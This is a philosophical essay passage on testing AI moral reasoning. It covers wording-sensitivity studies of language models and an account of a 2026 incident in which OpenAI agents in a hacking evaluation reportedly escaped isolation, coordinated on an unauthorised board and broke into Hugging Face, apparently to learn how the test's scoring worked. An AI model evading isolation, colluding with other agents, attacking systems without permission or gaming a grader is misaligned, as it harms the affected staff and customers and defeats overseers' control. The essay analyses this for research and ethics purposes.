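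The scores don't show exactly how many answers changed. The first program may have got just one more question wrong, or it may have corrected all five of its original mistakes and made six new ones, for a total of 11 changed answers. For the second program, the number must be between 25 and 35.

The hospital should also ask the original questions more than once, because language models often give different answers to the same question. If the second program's score varies between 70 and 95 without any rewording, the program is erratic rather than sensitive to wording. If it always gets 95 on the original wording, at least 25 of its good answers depended on features of the question unrelated to the patient. The 95 is then a poor guide to how it will do on the ward, where people will phrase questions differently.

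The first program has done better, but it hasn't yet shown that it responds to the facts that matter. A program that answered "Ask the doctor in charge" every time would also be unaffected by rewording, and a cautious panel might accept that answer in 95 cases out of 100. So the hospital should write a third set of questions in which an important fact has changed. For example, the patient is now allergic to the drug, or has already had 100 mg. If the right answer is different in all 100 new cases and the program changes its answer in 90 of them, it is probably responding to the right facts. If it changes only 10, it got its steady score of 94 mostly by repeating the same answers regardless of those facts.

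Passing both tests wouldn't show that the program cares about anyone, and some philosophers think an action has moral worth only if the agent cares. But a hospital could still easily choose between these two programs.

### Recent tests of language models

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests overemphasise whether a model's verdict is correct and neglect the quality of its reasoning. *Position* (2026) makes the related complaint that researchers have mostly tested what models value, not whether they can work out what those values require in practice. For example, a model might value relieving pain highly and still not see that this rules out giving a dose that would kill the patient.

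The way a test presents its cases can also make a model look more capable than it is. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found in *Discerning What Matters* that models did better than ordinary people on the usual short, tidy stories, but that several did worse when the morally relevant details were buried among irrelevant ones, as a patient's allergy might be on a real ward.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models on decisions rather than opinions. In one scenario, a model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals escape. The researchers wrote five versions of the scenario, each with five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Another 1,000 runs included information that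 settled the matter, such as a manager's permission to intervene. They did the same for two other scenarios, one about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and one about answering a customer's question about data.

They don't say which choice is right in the difficult cases. Instead, they check whether each model

- makes the same choice however they word the scenario,
- doesn't switch back and forth as the stakes rise,
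- doesn't choose more or less at random, and
- picks the option that everyone involved prefers and permits, when there is one.

None of the nine models did all of this in all three scenarios. For eight of them, rewording alone changed how often they made a particular choice by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario, and the largest change was 99 points. A model could do well in one scenario and poorly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the question about data.

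A model can get a high overall score despite doing poorly on one of the four checks. In the data scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, so its scores on the first three checks were nearly perfect. In some runs it kept disclosing them even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. It picked the option everyone preferred in only a little over 70% of the clear cases, which gives it 0.43 on the fourth check, where guessing scores 0. The overall score is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, or roughly (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.43)^¼ = 0.81, which is one of the best in this scenario.

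Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models aren't yet the kind of thing that anyone can meaningfully align with human values. This seems too strong a conclusion to draw from three scenarios with only two choices each. They also didn't give the scenarios to people, who can be swayed by wording too. But the agents' results are bad enough to show that an assessor can learn very little from a single test with a single wording.

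Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They gave eight models 1,000 short moral stories and asked them to list everything in each story that mattered morally. Then they added distractions, such as irrelevant details, an emotional anecdote or an unrelated conversation, and asked again. A separate program scored how similar in meaning the two lists were. The lists with and without distractions had average scores between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated stories. The models often listed more or fewer items when distracted, but the items seemed to be about the same things.

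An average can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten considerations without distractions. When distractions are added, nine still have a close match at 0.9, but the patient's allergy is missing, and the nearest item to it scores only 0.6. The average is 0.87, higher than any model's result in the study. The researchers point out that a model could also score well by giving the same vague list every time.

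The two studies don't contradict each other, even though three of the models were in both, because a model can list what matters in a story without acting on it. GPT-5.4, for example, listed much the same considerations however much noise surrounded them, yet rewording could change how often it made a particular choice by 97 points. This fits Semler's distinction between noticing a consideration, treating it as a reason and acting on it. The models may be reasonably good at noticing considerations and unreliable at the other two, but this is only a guess because the studies used very different cases and settings.

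### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found on 20 July that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills.

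METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The outcome is the easiest thing to judge. A break-in can harm a company's staff and customers even if the company loses no data, because they have to find out what the intruder reached and may have to assume the worst until they know. These people are moral patients, though the company itself probably isn't, and the harm to them is the same whether the intruder was a person or a program.

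It is harder to say whether the agents did wrong. The case that they acted is much stronger than it is for the pump controller, because hundreds of them shared information and worked towards the same result over several days. If about 500 agents stayed out of the attack, joining it may not have been automatic, though those agents may only have been busy with something else. A consequentialist can say that the agents acted wrongly because getting on with the test was a better option. Semler would ask whether they had moral concepts. Her view that AI systems didn't act at all was about the systems of early 2025, and it is harder to defend for these agents.

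More surprisingly, METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers. That isn't malice towards Hugging Face. But a student who broke into an examiner's office to see how she marked essays would still have done something seriously wrong, even if he never looked for the questions, because he should have cared that it was her office.

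Whether we can say the same of the agents depends on whether they could care about the other company's permission, or at least take account of it. An assessor could test this by running a simulation many times and changing only whether the company had agreed to be a target. If 700 out of 1,200 agents attacked in both versions, permission would seem to make no difference to them. If nearly all attacked with permission and hardly any without it, they would be responding to something that matters morally, whatever was going on inside them. The real incident alone, in which 700 attacked without permission, doesn't show whether permission made a difference.

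The agents' messages are also useful evidence, and most burglaries leave much less evidence of this kind. But an agent may write a message to persuade other agents rather than to explain itself. The 700 agents also may not all have had the same aim, which may be one reason to take METR's qualifiers "seemed" and "mainly" seriously.

The agents couldn't answer for the attack in a way that would satisfy its victims, so OpenAI had to. OpenAI published its report on the same day as METR's, and had already paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the company over the break-in.

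The case hardly looks like a responsibility gap. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on this particular company, but it was testing how well its agents could hack, and developers isolate agents only when they think the agents might otherwise do something unwelcome. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on how well it had isolated the agents and what it knew about any weak points in that isolation.

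It is less clear which agents OpenAI ought to correct. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, point out that if one robot does something bad, engineers normally update every copy. If robots were moral agents, this would amount to blaming some of them for what they would have done in other circumstances. They compare this with a neighbourhood where almost every driver rolls through the same stop sign and one of them eventually hits a child. The drivers are equally careless, but most people would blame the one who hit the child far more than the rest.

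If OpenAI's 1,200 agents all ran on the same model, the 500 that stayed out of the attack may have done so only because of their tasks or the messages they saw. It would be unfair to punish 500 people because they might have joined an attack in other circumstances. But changing a program isn't a punishment, and OpenAI would be foolish to correct only the 700 agents that joined in.
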